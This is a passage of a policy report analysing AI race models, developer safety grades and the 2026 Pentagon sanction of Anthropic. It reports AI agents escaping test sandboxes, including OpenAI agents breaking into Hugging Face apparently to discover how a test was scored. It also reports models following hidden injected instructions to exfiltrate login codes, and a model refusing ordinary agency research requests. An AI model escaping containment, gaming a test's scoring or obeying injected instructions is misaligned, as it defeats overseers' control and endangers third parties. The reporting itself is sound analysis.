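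Gan finds that when one developer holds back slightly, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times each developer's guaranteed stake, where *N* is the number of developers. This multiple is 3 for three developers, 8 for four and 15 for five, and Gan's example is exactly at the three-developer threshold. If one developer drops out completely, the same equations give lower multiples of 1, 5 and 11. Nobody knows the real ratio of prize to stake, but with more competitors, the prize must be bigger for one developer's halt to slow the rest.

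One developer's complete exit changes its rivals' incentive to race only modestly. If the prize is worth three times the stake, the exit weakens that incentive by 10% when there were originally three developers and strengthens it by about 7% when there were five. In Gan's calibration, five developers would already be racing at full speed, so the exit could not make the others go faster.

### How much worse would the remaining developers have to be?

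Gan also compares races that begin with different numbers of developers. Two developers put 11% of their computing into research and face a 53% risk, while four or five put in 95%, the most they can, and face an 81% risk. This suggests that removing one developer can lead the rest to race less hard.

These figures allow a rough break-even calculation, which Gan does not make. A 53% risk is a cumulative hazard of −ln 0.47, or 0.76, compared with 1.39 for three developers. If the remaining two developers kept the same speed, they would have to be about 1.8 times as hazardous (1.39 ÷ 0.76) to cancel the reduction in risk. If one of the three nearly stops, which gives a 57% risk, the multiple is about 1.7.

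The 11% figure probably overstates how much the remaining developers slow down when a competitor leaves. Gan assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers, so when one of three leaves, each remaining developer's share rises from a third to a half. That larger share gives each more reason to slow down. If each developer's own danger instead stays the same, Gan's alternative formula implies that the other two slow only to about 35%, the same as when one developer nearly stops.

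All the numbers are illustrative. The 75% risk and the 18-month race come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers use 50% of their computing for research and then set the strength of the contest to produce that figure. The model's developers are identical, so it provides no evidence on whether real rivals are 1.8 times as hazardous.

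The rivals also slow down only because they believe development is dangerous. When full-speed development carries a 75% risk, taking a month longer than the racing pace removes 8.3% of hazard. At a 10% risk it removes 0.63%, which is too little to outweigh impatience alone, so developers would race even without a prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. Those surveys did not ask about a full-speed race, which should be riskier, but a rival that applied such figures to its own race would hardly respond to a competitor's halt.

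The model also leaves customer revenue out of the developers' payoffs, so they lose nothing by moving computing into research, and only the fear of catastrophe holds them back. Giving them a halted developer's chips would not give them a reason to go faster. Real developers are short of chips and care about revenue, so the model probably understates how much they would gain from the extra chips.

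### Does a halt concentrate the race or scatter it?

If more competitors make the race more dangerous, the effect of a halt depends partly on whether the developer's resources go to one big rival or many small ones. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts resources from safety towards speed, according to Gan's summary. A halt that sent a leading developer's researchers to a dozen start-ups could therefore be worse than one that sent them all to Google, at least once the start-ups had enough chips to compete.

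A dominant developer may also discourage others from competing. Economists have studied this effect in patent races since the 1980s. A competitor that falls too far behind may give up, since it would pay the full cost of research with little chance of winning. Removing the leader could bring such competitors back. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an informal online conversation from 2026, antra, a contributor to the AI group Anima Labs, similarly claims that few people outside the leading developers work on better training methods because they expect those developers to get there first, and that a pause would scatter the research into places that are hard to monitor. The effect is plausible, but antra gave no evidence of its size, and outsiders would still face competition from whichever leading developers carried on.

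### Pacing with a rival who can see you

Gan's developers choose one research share and keep it for the whole race, so they can't respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two companies change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and public preparation, rises steadily but more slowly than a company can develop AI at full speed. There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that ends both companies' profits can happen at any time, and the chance never falls as that company moves further past the threshold.

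The outcome depends on how the danger compares with the profits from advancing. If the danger is low, the companies cannot sustain a slowdown, because either would do better by racing. If it is high, it is not stable for both to race forever, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. In between, two outcomes are stable: both companies race, or both stay at the safety threshold.

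The boundaries depend on three quantities: *g*, the speed at which the threshold rises, as a fraction of full development speed; *α*, how strongly a company's own progress raises its profits; and *β*, how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. The lower boundary is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and the upper one is (1 − *g*)*α*. In one example, Fudenberg and Koh set *g* to 0.5, *α* to 2 and *β* to 1, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. They choose a danger of 0.9, which is in the middle range.

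In that example, a company with a small lead slows down to match the safety threshold while its rival keeps going at full speed. If the rival also slows down once it catches up, both stay safe from then on. If it keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety. The leader then earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have earned if it had never slowed down.

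The rival therefore races to catch up whether or not it will later cooperate. If competitors close the gap in the first months of a halt, it is still too early to tell whether restraint has failed, though observers could easily conclude that it has.

Developers can also sustain such an arrangement by threatening to start racing again. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under some conditions, two companies can keep to the safe pace if each will race forever once the other exceeds it. A developer that chooses to pause can make that threat, but one under a government order to stop cannot, unless the government would lift the order when rivals raced ahead.

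Secrecy makes cooperation harder. A company that can hide its newest models can build a lead before its rival finds out, and the longer it can hide them, the more tempting this becomes. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help by reporting progress before release. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. In their model, teams choose only once, so a team can use the information to cut corners but can't reward a rival's restraint. Companies that release several models a year are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's case.

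The models also differ on what happens if a halted developer's staff produce safety research that everyone can use. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes cooperation easier because the safe pace rises and companies give up less by keeping to it. In Gan's model, developers use some of the extra safety to go faster. When safety research is 25% more productive, they raise their research share from 50% to 61%. Risk falls to 66% instead of the 63% it would have reached at their old speed, but they still keep most of the benefit.

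### What people did in a simulated race

Direct evidence of how people behave in such races is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play companies racing in pairs. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize, but each unsafe choice raised the winner's risk of a setback that would cost them everything they had earned. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

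The results did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%, and scores on a separate test of risk tolerance did not predict players' choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their opponents. When the players were level and a player's own last choice had been safe, the odds of that player choosing unsafe development were a little under twice as high if the opponent's last choice had been unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also chose unsafe development more often, which is the finding in the paper's title, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just played safe, being further ahead went with fewer unsafe choices, but the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p*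 = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimate was that being further ahead went with more unsafe choices.

Taken at face value, the results are mildly encouraging about a leader's halt. A halt would put a rival in front and show that rival a competitor acting carefully, and both conditions were associated with safer play in the game. But these findings were exploratory, and patterns that researchers find after their main hypotheses fail often don't hold up in later studies. The game also left out the most important danger in the formal models, that one player's recklessness could cause a catastrophe for the other. Players couldn't stop completely either, because even safe players moved forward every round.

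### A halt as a warning

Developers disagree about how dangerous the technology is, and a costly halt by one can change the others' minds. The models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh leave this out, because everyone in them already knows the danger.

How much a rival should learn from a company's halt depends on how likely the company was to stop for other reasons. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the next generation of models is seriously dangerous. It expects a competitor to halt 50% of the time if the models are that dangerous and 5% of the time if they aren't. By Bayes' rule, a halt should raise its estimate of the danger from 20% to 71%. But if the rival thinks companies often halt for other reasons, such as technical trouble or a wish for favourable regulation, and so replaces the 5% with 25%, its estimate should rise only to 33%.

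A halted developer might influence its rivals more by publishing convincing evidence of danger than by stopping work. In Gan's model, delaying a month relative to the racing pace removes nearly five times as much hazard when the risk at full speed is 75% as when it is 25%. By comparison, one developer's complete exit from a three-way race reduces the incentive to race for the prize by only a tenth.

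Rivals learn less from a halt when the developer gives up little by stopping. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its six-week delay, so rivals had little reason to think it was making a great sacrifice. Rivals also need a way to check that training has stopped. If the developer doesn't publish an explanation, they can assume that the problem lies in its methods and that their own models are fine.

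When a developer halts voluntarily, governments, which could impose a common rule, may take the warning more seriously than competitors do, because governments don't lose sales by believing it. If a government instead shuts a developer down to punish it over a contract dispute, rivals learn nothing about how dangerous the models are, but they may learn what the government will punish, as Megaupload's competitors did.

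A halt can also draw rivals' attention to the kind of model it is meant to prevent. If a company stops because its new model is alarmingly capable, rivals learn that such a model is possible, and perhaps that they are closer to building one than they thought. The company can limit what they learn by describing the danger and the tests that revealed it while keeping the training method secret. But the more it leaves out, the harder it will be for a sceptical rival to check that the danger is real.

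## Are the likely successors less careful?

Developers are identical in Gan's model, but real ones take different precautions, so the effect of a halt depends on which companies gain from it.

The successors depend on who stops. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently held the top two places, so each is the other's most likely successor, though Google could take a large share from either. If Google stopped, those two would probably gain most. Meta and xAI could also gain some customers, and if one of them stopped, most of its customers would probably go to the top three. Chinese developers would gain most if every leading US company stopped, or among customers who want a cheap model they can run themselves. If a Chinese developer stopped, others such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai would be the obvious replacements.

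### How the developers compare

The broadest recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. They relied on public documents and a survey of the companies, and the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain grades, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

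Some indicators have little to do with precautions. Companies could gain credit for answering the institute's survey or endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, and other indicators cover whistleblowing, watermarks and military work. The table therefore adds an average of the three domains closest to precautions: risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety (plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people). These averages are approximate because they are based on rounded letter grades. The last column comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored companies' published policies on catastrophic risk.

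| Developer | Overall Index score | Average of the three precaution domains | Score for published framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.1 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.0 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.8 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.0 | 21% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.2 | None published |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.2 | None published |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.6 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0 | None published |
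| Mistral | 0.33 | 0 | None published |

On the narrower average, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks from 0.38 points to about 0.1, and xAI moves ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba. The large gaps are between Google and Meta, and between Meta and the companies below it. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, and the Future of Life Institute relayed the criticism that companies promote their products as safer than others when they differ only marginally on the largest risks. If that criticism is right, moving work from one of the top three to another would change those risks very little.

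The reviewers were much harsher on xAI. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, no tests of whether its models could automate AI research, and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. They also cited reports that users had made its chatbot, Grok, generate sexual images of children on a large scale. But the reviewers found weaknesses at the leaders too. OpenAI's executives can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI disclosed that its staff were already using a model widely inside the company before outside testers had finished their work. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which body could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

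Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, looked only at what companies had promised in writing. They scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34% overall, while a company that adopted the best provision any of the 12 had written on each point would have scored 54%. The differences were widest on governance, which covers who makes decisions about risk and who checks them. Anthropic scored 49% there, OpenAI 35% and Google DeepMind 12%. On measures to reduce risk, such as security and safeguards against misuse, Anthropic scored 41%, OpenAI 38% and xAI 5%. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the commitment to pause.

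### Promises, disclosure and practice

A written promise is weak evidence of care. As Stelling and colleagues point out, xAI had promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, it also exceeded the specific limits on hacking ability in xAI's draft framework, and xAI left those limits out of the final framework the next month. Scoring companies on paperwork would also underrate one that has good internal practice but documents little of it.

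The graders also disagree when they measure different things. Meta scored one point higher than Google in the framework study because its policy described threats in more detail and used firmer language. AI Lab Watch, a project that also counted research and other evidence, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. The two main comparisons are not fully independent, since the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of its six domains. SaferAI also had a conflict of interest because it helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company, which then came third.

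Companies that disclose more tend to get better grades on the Index. The four companies that did not answer the institute's survey (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) took the bottom four places. xAI had answered for every earlier edition, so part of its fall may be due to not answering this time. Mistral told AFP that the assessment didn't suit its approach of releasing open-weight models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is partly fair for safeguards that work only on a developer's own servers, but Mistral could still test its models for dangerous abilities before publishing them.

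Companies rarely reveal how well they guard model weights, so the institute could not grade them on it. This is a serious omission, because a rival with excellent testing but poor security could still have its model stolen. The reviewers also could not check companies' claims.

Anthropic's own grades show how hard these scores are to interpret. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), reviewers gave its safety framework a C+. By the summer edition, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, yet the grade rose to a B−. One reviewer wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic had also promised regular risk reports and outside review of them, which may explain the higher grade. Still, a reader who saw only the grades would conclude that Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

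### The test incidents of 2026

During tests in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached computer systems outside the test environment. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which investigated, reported that about 700 agents took part and that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. Most of these incidents became public after the Index reviewers had received their evidence, so they did not affect the grades.

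A commenter quoted in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* argued that the incidents show what a malicious user could do with such a model but little about the model's own goals, because tests put models under pressures that are rare in ordinary work. The commenter had left Anthropic's Fable to work unsupervised on hard problems and had seen nothing similar. The commenter may be right about the models' goals, though one person's experience is weak evidence. The argument does little to excuse the companies, since a developer that tests a model's hacking ability has to keep the test isolated from other people's computers.

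The incidents don't show that the leaders are less careful than xAI or DeepSeek. A developer is more likely to have such an incident if its models are better at hacking and it tests them more, and more likely to report one if it monitors them closely. A company that runs few tests may have no reported incidents because its models never had the opportunity to cause one, or because it didn't check for them.

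Chinese models can also get out of test environments. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-generated summary on its incident monitor, reports that a Moonshot model used a configuration flaw to reach the internet during security tests in Britain, but did no direct harm. The flaw was in the test environment, so the case is little evidence of how careful Moonshot is. The Future of Life Institute also recorded an Alibaba system that acted without permission, and reviewers thought Alibaba had handled the incident properly.

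The incidents affect the danger ratio because they suggest that the leaders' own work is more dangerous than their grades imply. Suppose someone thought that a unit of activity risked 10 units of harm at the leader and 30 at a rival, a ratio of 3. If the incidents lead them to add 10 to both figures, the ratio falls to 40 ÷ 20 = 2. To keep it at 3, they would have to add 30 to the rival's figure. Containment failures at the highest-graded developers therefore weaken the power-vacuum argument, unless there is reason to think that the rivals' containment is worse in the same proportion.

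### Chinese developers' precautions

No leading Chinese developer has published a framework of the kind that Stelling and colleagues scored. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, promised one at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul but had not produced it when Stelling and colleagues wrote. Alibaba and DeepSeek made no such promise there. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the same 12 companies, none of which is Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including these three, signed a domestic set of safety commitments, but the commitments are general and set no thresholds for dangerous capability. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has gone further and published a detailed framework with the consultancy Concordia AI.

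Chinese companies have less need to write their own rules because the state writes many for them. Since August 2023, developers of chatbots and similar services for the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under an official technical standard, they should test a model with at least 2,000 questions and confirm that it refuses at least 95% of those it ought to refuse. These requirements are harder to ignore than an American company's voluntary policy because regulators can keep a service off the market. But much of their content concerns political speech, discrimination and privacy. They also don't cover models used only inside a company, where the first signs of a loss of control might appear. China's national AI safety framework discusses loss of control, but it is non-binding guidance.

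The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law so that they wouldn't mistake a lack of voluntary documents for a lack of rules. The reviewers credited Z.ai with some safety research, preparations for incidents and measures against threats from models in internal use, but still thought its grade owed more to Chinese regulation than to its own efforts. They described leaving extreme risks entirely to the government as "complete passivity". That criticism is fair for dangers the rules don't address, but less fair for those they do, because a developer that obeys a binding rule may take better precautions than one that writes its own and later weakens it.

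Government tests offer more direct evidence, at least about misuse. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models were less secure than US models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports the results of two tests. When testers used publicly known tricks to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and similar requests in 95–100% of cases, compared with 5–12% for US models. When testers hid malicious instructions in material the model was working on, DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out login codes in 37% of cases, compared with 4% for US models.

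A later Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did considerably better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used a publicly known trick, and none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it. But it refused none of the ten tasks to build a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than US ones. CAISI and Britain's AISI also found that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

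These tests compare the developers' services on unequal terms. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but tested the US models as customers receive them, with extra filters that block dangerous requests. Z.ai may also have filters on its own service. The comparison is reasonable for measuring misuse, since a criminal can also download GLM-5.2, but it is weaker evidence of how carefully Z.ai runs its business. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls against China, so more tests by other governments would help. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department called US testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic" in Just Security. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

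Weak safeguards do less damage in a less capable model. Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but TechInformed reported that it never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious result, in 41 tasks based on flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. With their extra filters switched off, the strongest models in the comparison did so in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

### What open weights change

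Publishing a model's weights removes several precautions. Users who run the model themselves can strip out its refusals, the developer can't see what they do with it, and nobody can withdraw it if a new danger is discovered. By this report's definition, a developer that publishes its model's weights is therefore less careful than one that keeps an equally capable model closed. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after the government tests.

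But a halt would add less to this danger than it seems to, because criminals can use public weights whether or not Anthropic is operating. The customers who moved to GLM-5.2 would mostly be lawful and have no wish to remove its safeguards. They might be more exposed to hijacking, and the public would lose whatever protection Anthropic's monitoring had provided against the few bad actors among them. A halt would add much more danger if the extra money and attention allowed Chinese developers to publish a stronger model sooner. Some Western companies also publish weights, so this danger does not come only from China.

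### Care can change

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the winter and summer editions of the rankings, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI's overall grade slipped from C+ to C. A successor judged by its winter ranking might therefore have looked quite different half a year later.

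Growth could make a successor more careful by bringing it under stricter law. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, so its revenue would have to grow almost fivefold before the requirement applied. Even then, California might struggle to enforce the law against a company in Beijing. Some evidence suggests that law changes what developers publish, and perhaps how they behave. The Future of Life Institute noted that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached, though it thought these often lacked measurable thresholds and independent audits.

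Competition, however, pushes developers to be less careful. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, and one reviewer saw similar exemptions across the industry. In the simulated race, players who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development more often, which hints at the same problem.

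Because of exemptions like these, a halt could change how careful the remaining companies are. If the most careful developer stopped, the others would no longer have to match its standards and could more easily claim that they were following normal practice. They would instead lose their best excuse for relaxing if the least careful developer stopped. A government that wants successors to be careful might therefore achieve more by removing these exemptions than by choosing which company should lead.

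### A range for the danger ratio

Nobody has measured harm per unit of activity at any developer, and safety grades can't be converted into it, so a company with half of another's score isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. CAISI's DeepSeek results come closest to giving a ratio, since models that comply with 95–100% of harmful requests are about 8 to 20 times as compliant as models that comply with 5–12%. That ratio would still overstate the difference in harm, because determined attackers can sometimes get around the better safeguards, and because the more compliant models are less capable and therefore less useful to them.

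The ranges below are therefore judgements. They assume that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google stops, and they cover precautions but not what a government might do with the technology.

| Who takes over the activity | Plausible danger ratio | Main reason | Break-even replacement share at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another of the top three | 0.7–1.5 | Small differences in grades, and failures of containment at all three | 0.67 |
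| Meta | 1–2 | Less testing and weaker oversight | 0.50 |
| xAI | 1–4 | Little testing and no binding link between results and releases | 0.25 |
| Chinese developers of open-weight models | Below 1 for the hardest hacking, perhaps up to 10 for misuse within the model's abilities | Removable safeguards but weaker models | 0.10 |

Reducing the last row to one figure requires knowing which harm matters most, and the low end will rise as Chinese models catch up. When activity moves among the top three, the ratio is more likely to be above 1 if Anthropic is the one that stops, but the evidence also fits a ratio of exactly 1. If xAI stopped and the top three took over its work, the ratio would be between 0.25 and 1, so the halt would not be harmful however much of that work they took over.

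Activity would go to several successors, and a small share of it could account for most of the danger. Suppose 70% of the activity that moves goes to the rest of the top three at a ratio of 1.2, 20% goes to xAI at 3, and 10% goes to Chinese developers at 5. The average ratio is 0.84 + 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.94, and more than half of the danger comes from the 30% of activity that left the top three. If all of it had stayed there, the ratio would have been 1.2.

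## What happened when the US government sanctioned Anthropic?

In 2026 the US government sanctioned Anthropic, which had the best grades in the AI Safety Index, and rivals began taking over its defence work within hours. This is the closest case to a direct test of the power-vacuum argument about sanctions. It is an imperfect test because the dispute was about limits on use, and a court blocked much of the sanction after four weeks.

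### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms for defence work allowed officials to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control.

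In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two restrictions. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that similar wording go into all the Pentagon's contracts for AI services.

Amodei defended the surveillance limit by arguing that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, a government can lawfully buy many kinds of personal data, and AI could combine them into a detailed profile of almost anyone. He defended the weapons limit by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people. The weapons limit was therefore partly a precaution against accidents, and a successor without it would be less careful in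 that respect.

The Pentagon objected that a supplier with such limits would hold a veto over military operations. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, but wanted elected leaders and the law to set the limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could phone the company for an exception when they needed one. A commander in the middle of an operation might not have time to call. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, made the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may decline the military's business, but said it may not embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

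This is a serious argument for choosing another supplier, and Anthropic didn't dispute the Pentagon's right to do so. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the work elsewhere. On 24 February Hegseth gave him three days to accept the new terms. If Anthropic refused, the government would either bar it from federal work as a security risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

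### The sanction and its real scope

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

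Taken literally, Hegseth's ban could have crippled Anthropic, because Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing capacity, are defence contractors. But the formal designation, dated 3 March, only excluded Anthropic's products from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. Contractors could still use Claude for other customers. Within days, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all said they would keep offering Claude outside defence work.

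Hegseth relied on two laws. Section 3252 of the military code covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) covers the risk that "any person" might do something similar, including manipulating how a product works. The difference between "adversary" and "any person" later decided the two court cases.

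Michael set out most of the government's reasoning in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that this risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms, behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and questioned how the military had used Claude in one operation. Two days later he emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." If he believed Anthropic might sabotage the military, it is hard to see why he would have wanted a contract with it.

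### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's wider ban and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. On 27 August, she ruled against the government on most of the case. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already running on Pentagon systems. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque, and argued instead that it had lost trust in the company. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them.

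The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, let the FASCSA designation stand. In April it declined to suspend the designation during the case, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military during a conflict. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". But he held that training Claude to refuse some tasks counts as manipulating it under FASCSA, whatever the motive.

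The courts also disagreed about retaliation. Katsas stressed that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused the contract term, as a long extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows. Lin stressed that the Pentagon had also tolerated the two limits for years, and that it acted the day after Amodei publicly criticised it. Amodei both refused the term and criticised the Pentagon in his statement of 26 February, so the dates alone can't show which prompted it to act. Hegseth's complaints about the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" support Lin's reading, while the deadline he set two days before Amodei's statement supports Katsas's.

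The evidence that Claude might fail in a crisis was thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) identifies two incidents that the appeals court relied on:

- Claude had refused some requests from researchers at a federal agency. Lin's order identifies the agency as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial model, and records that Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.
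- Anthropic had, in Steptoe's summary, asserted that a military operation would break its terms. Lin found only that an unnamed executive had made a comment to a software supplier, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the sanction that he had no objection. Media reports that Anthropic put before the appeals court identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

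The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also test each new version of Claude before anyone uses it in operations. Those tests could miss a refusal that appears only in unusual conditions, but so could tests of any other supplier's model.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November.

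For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and contracts, while Lin's permanent injunction protects Anthropic's other federal business. Contractors don't have to remove Claude until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The Pentagon set itself a 30 September deadline to end all activities involving Anthropic.

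### Who took over the classified work

Until February 2026, Claude was the only leading model in use on the Pentagon's classified networks. But Google, OpenAI and xAI already had Pentagon agreements from 2025 worth up to $200 million each, and their models were available on GenAI.mil for unclassified work.

xAI agreed to all lawful uses on classified networks a few days before the sanction. OpenAI announced its own classified agreement on the night of 27 February, hours after Hegseth's post. Google followed in April. In May the Pentagon announced classified agreements with a longer list of companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Reflection AI, a start-up that develops open-weight models. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from, and he was right that they would accept his terms.

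| Developer | Accepted all lawful uses? | Limit on domestic surveillance | Limit on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | No mass surveillance of Americans | No lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | Yes, with stated limits | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data (added in March) | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
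| Google | Yes, according to press reports | Not intended for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | Not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
| xAI | Yes | No published limit beyond the law | No published limit beyond the law |

OpenAI described its limits as red lines much like Anthropic's. The main difference was that OpenAI's contract tied them largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons, so that limit could weaken without OpenAI's consent. In an internal memo that leaked on 4 March, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the contract, but the wording on weapons in OpenAI's contract supports part of his criticism.

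OpenAI also kept some practical control. It said it would supply its models only through the cloud, run its own safety filters and involve employees with security clearances. OpenAI could therefore learn more about how the military uses its models than Anthropic did, since Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or technically enforce its contract terms. A weaker written limit with some monitoring might constrain the military as much as a stronger one that nobody can check.

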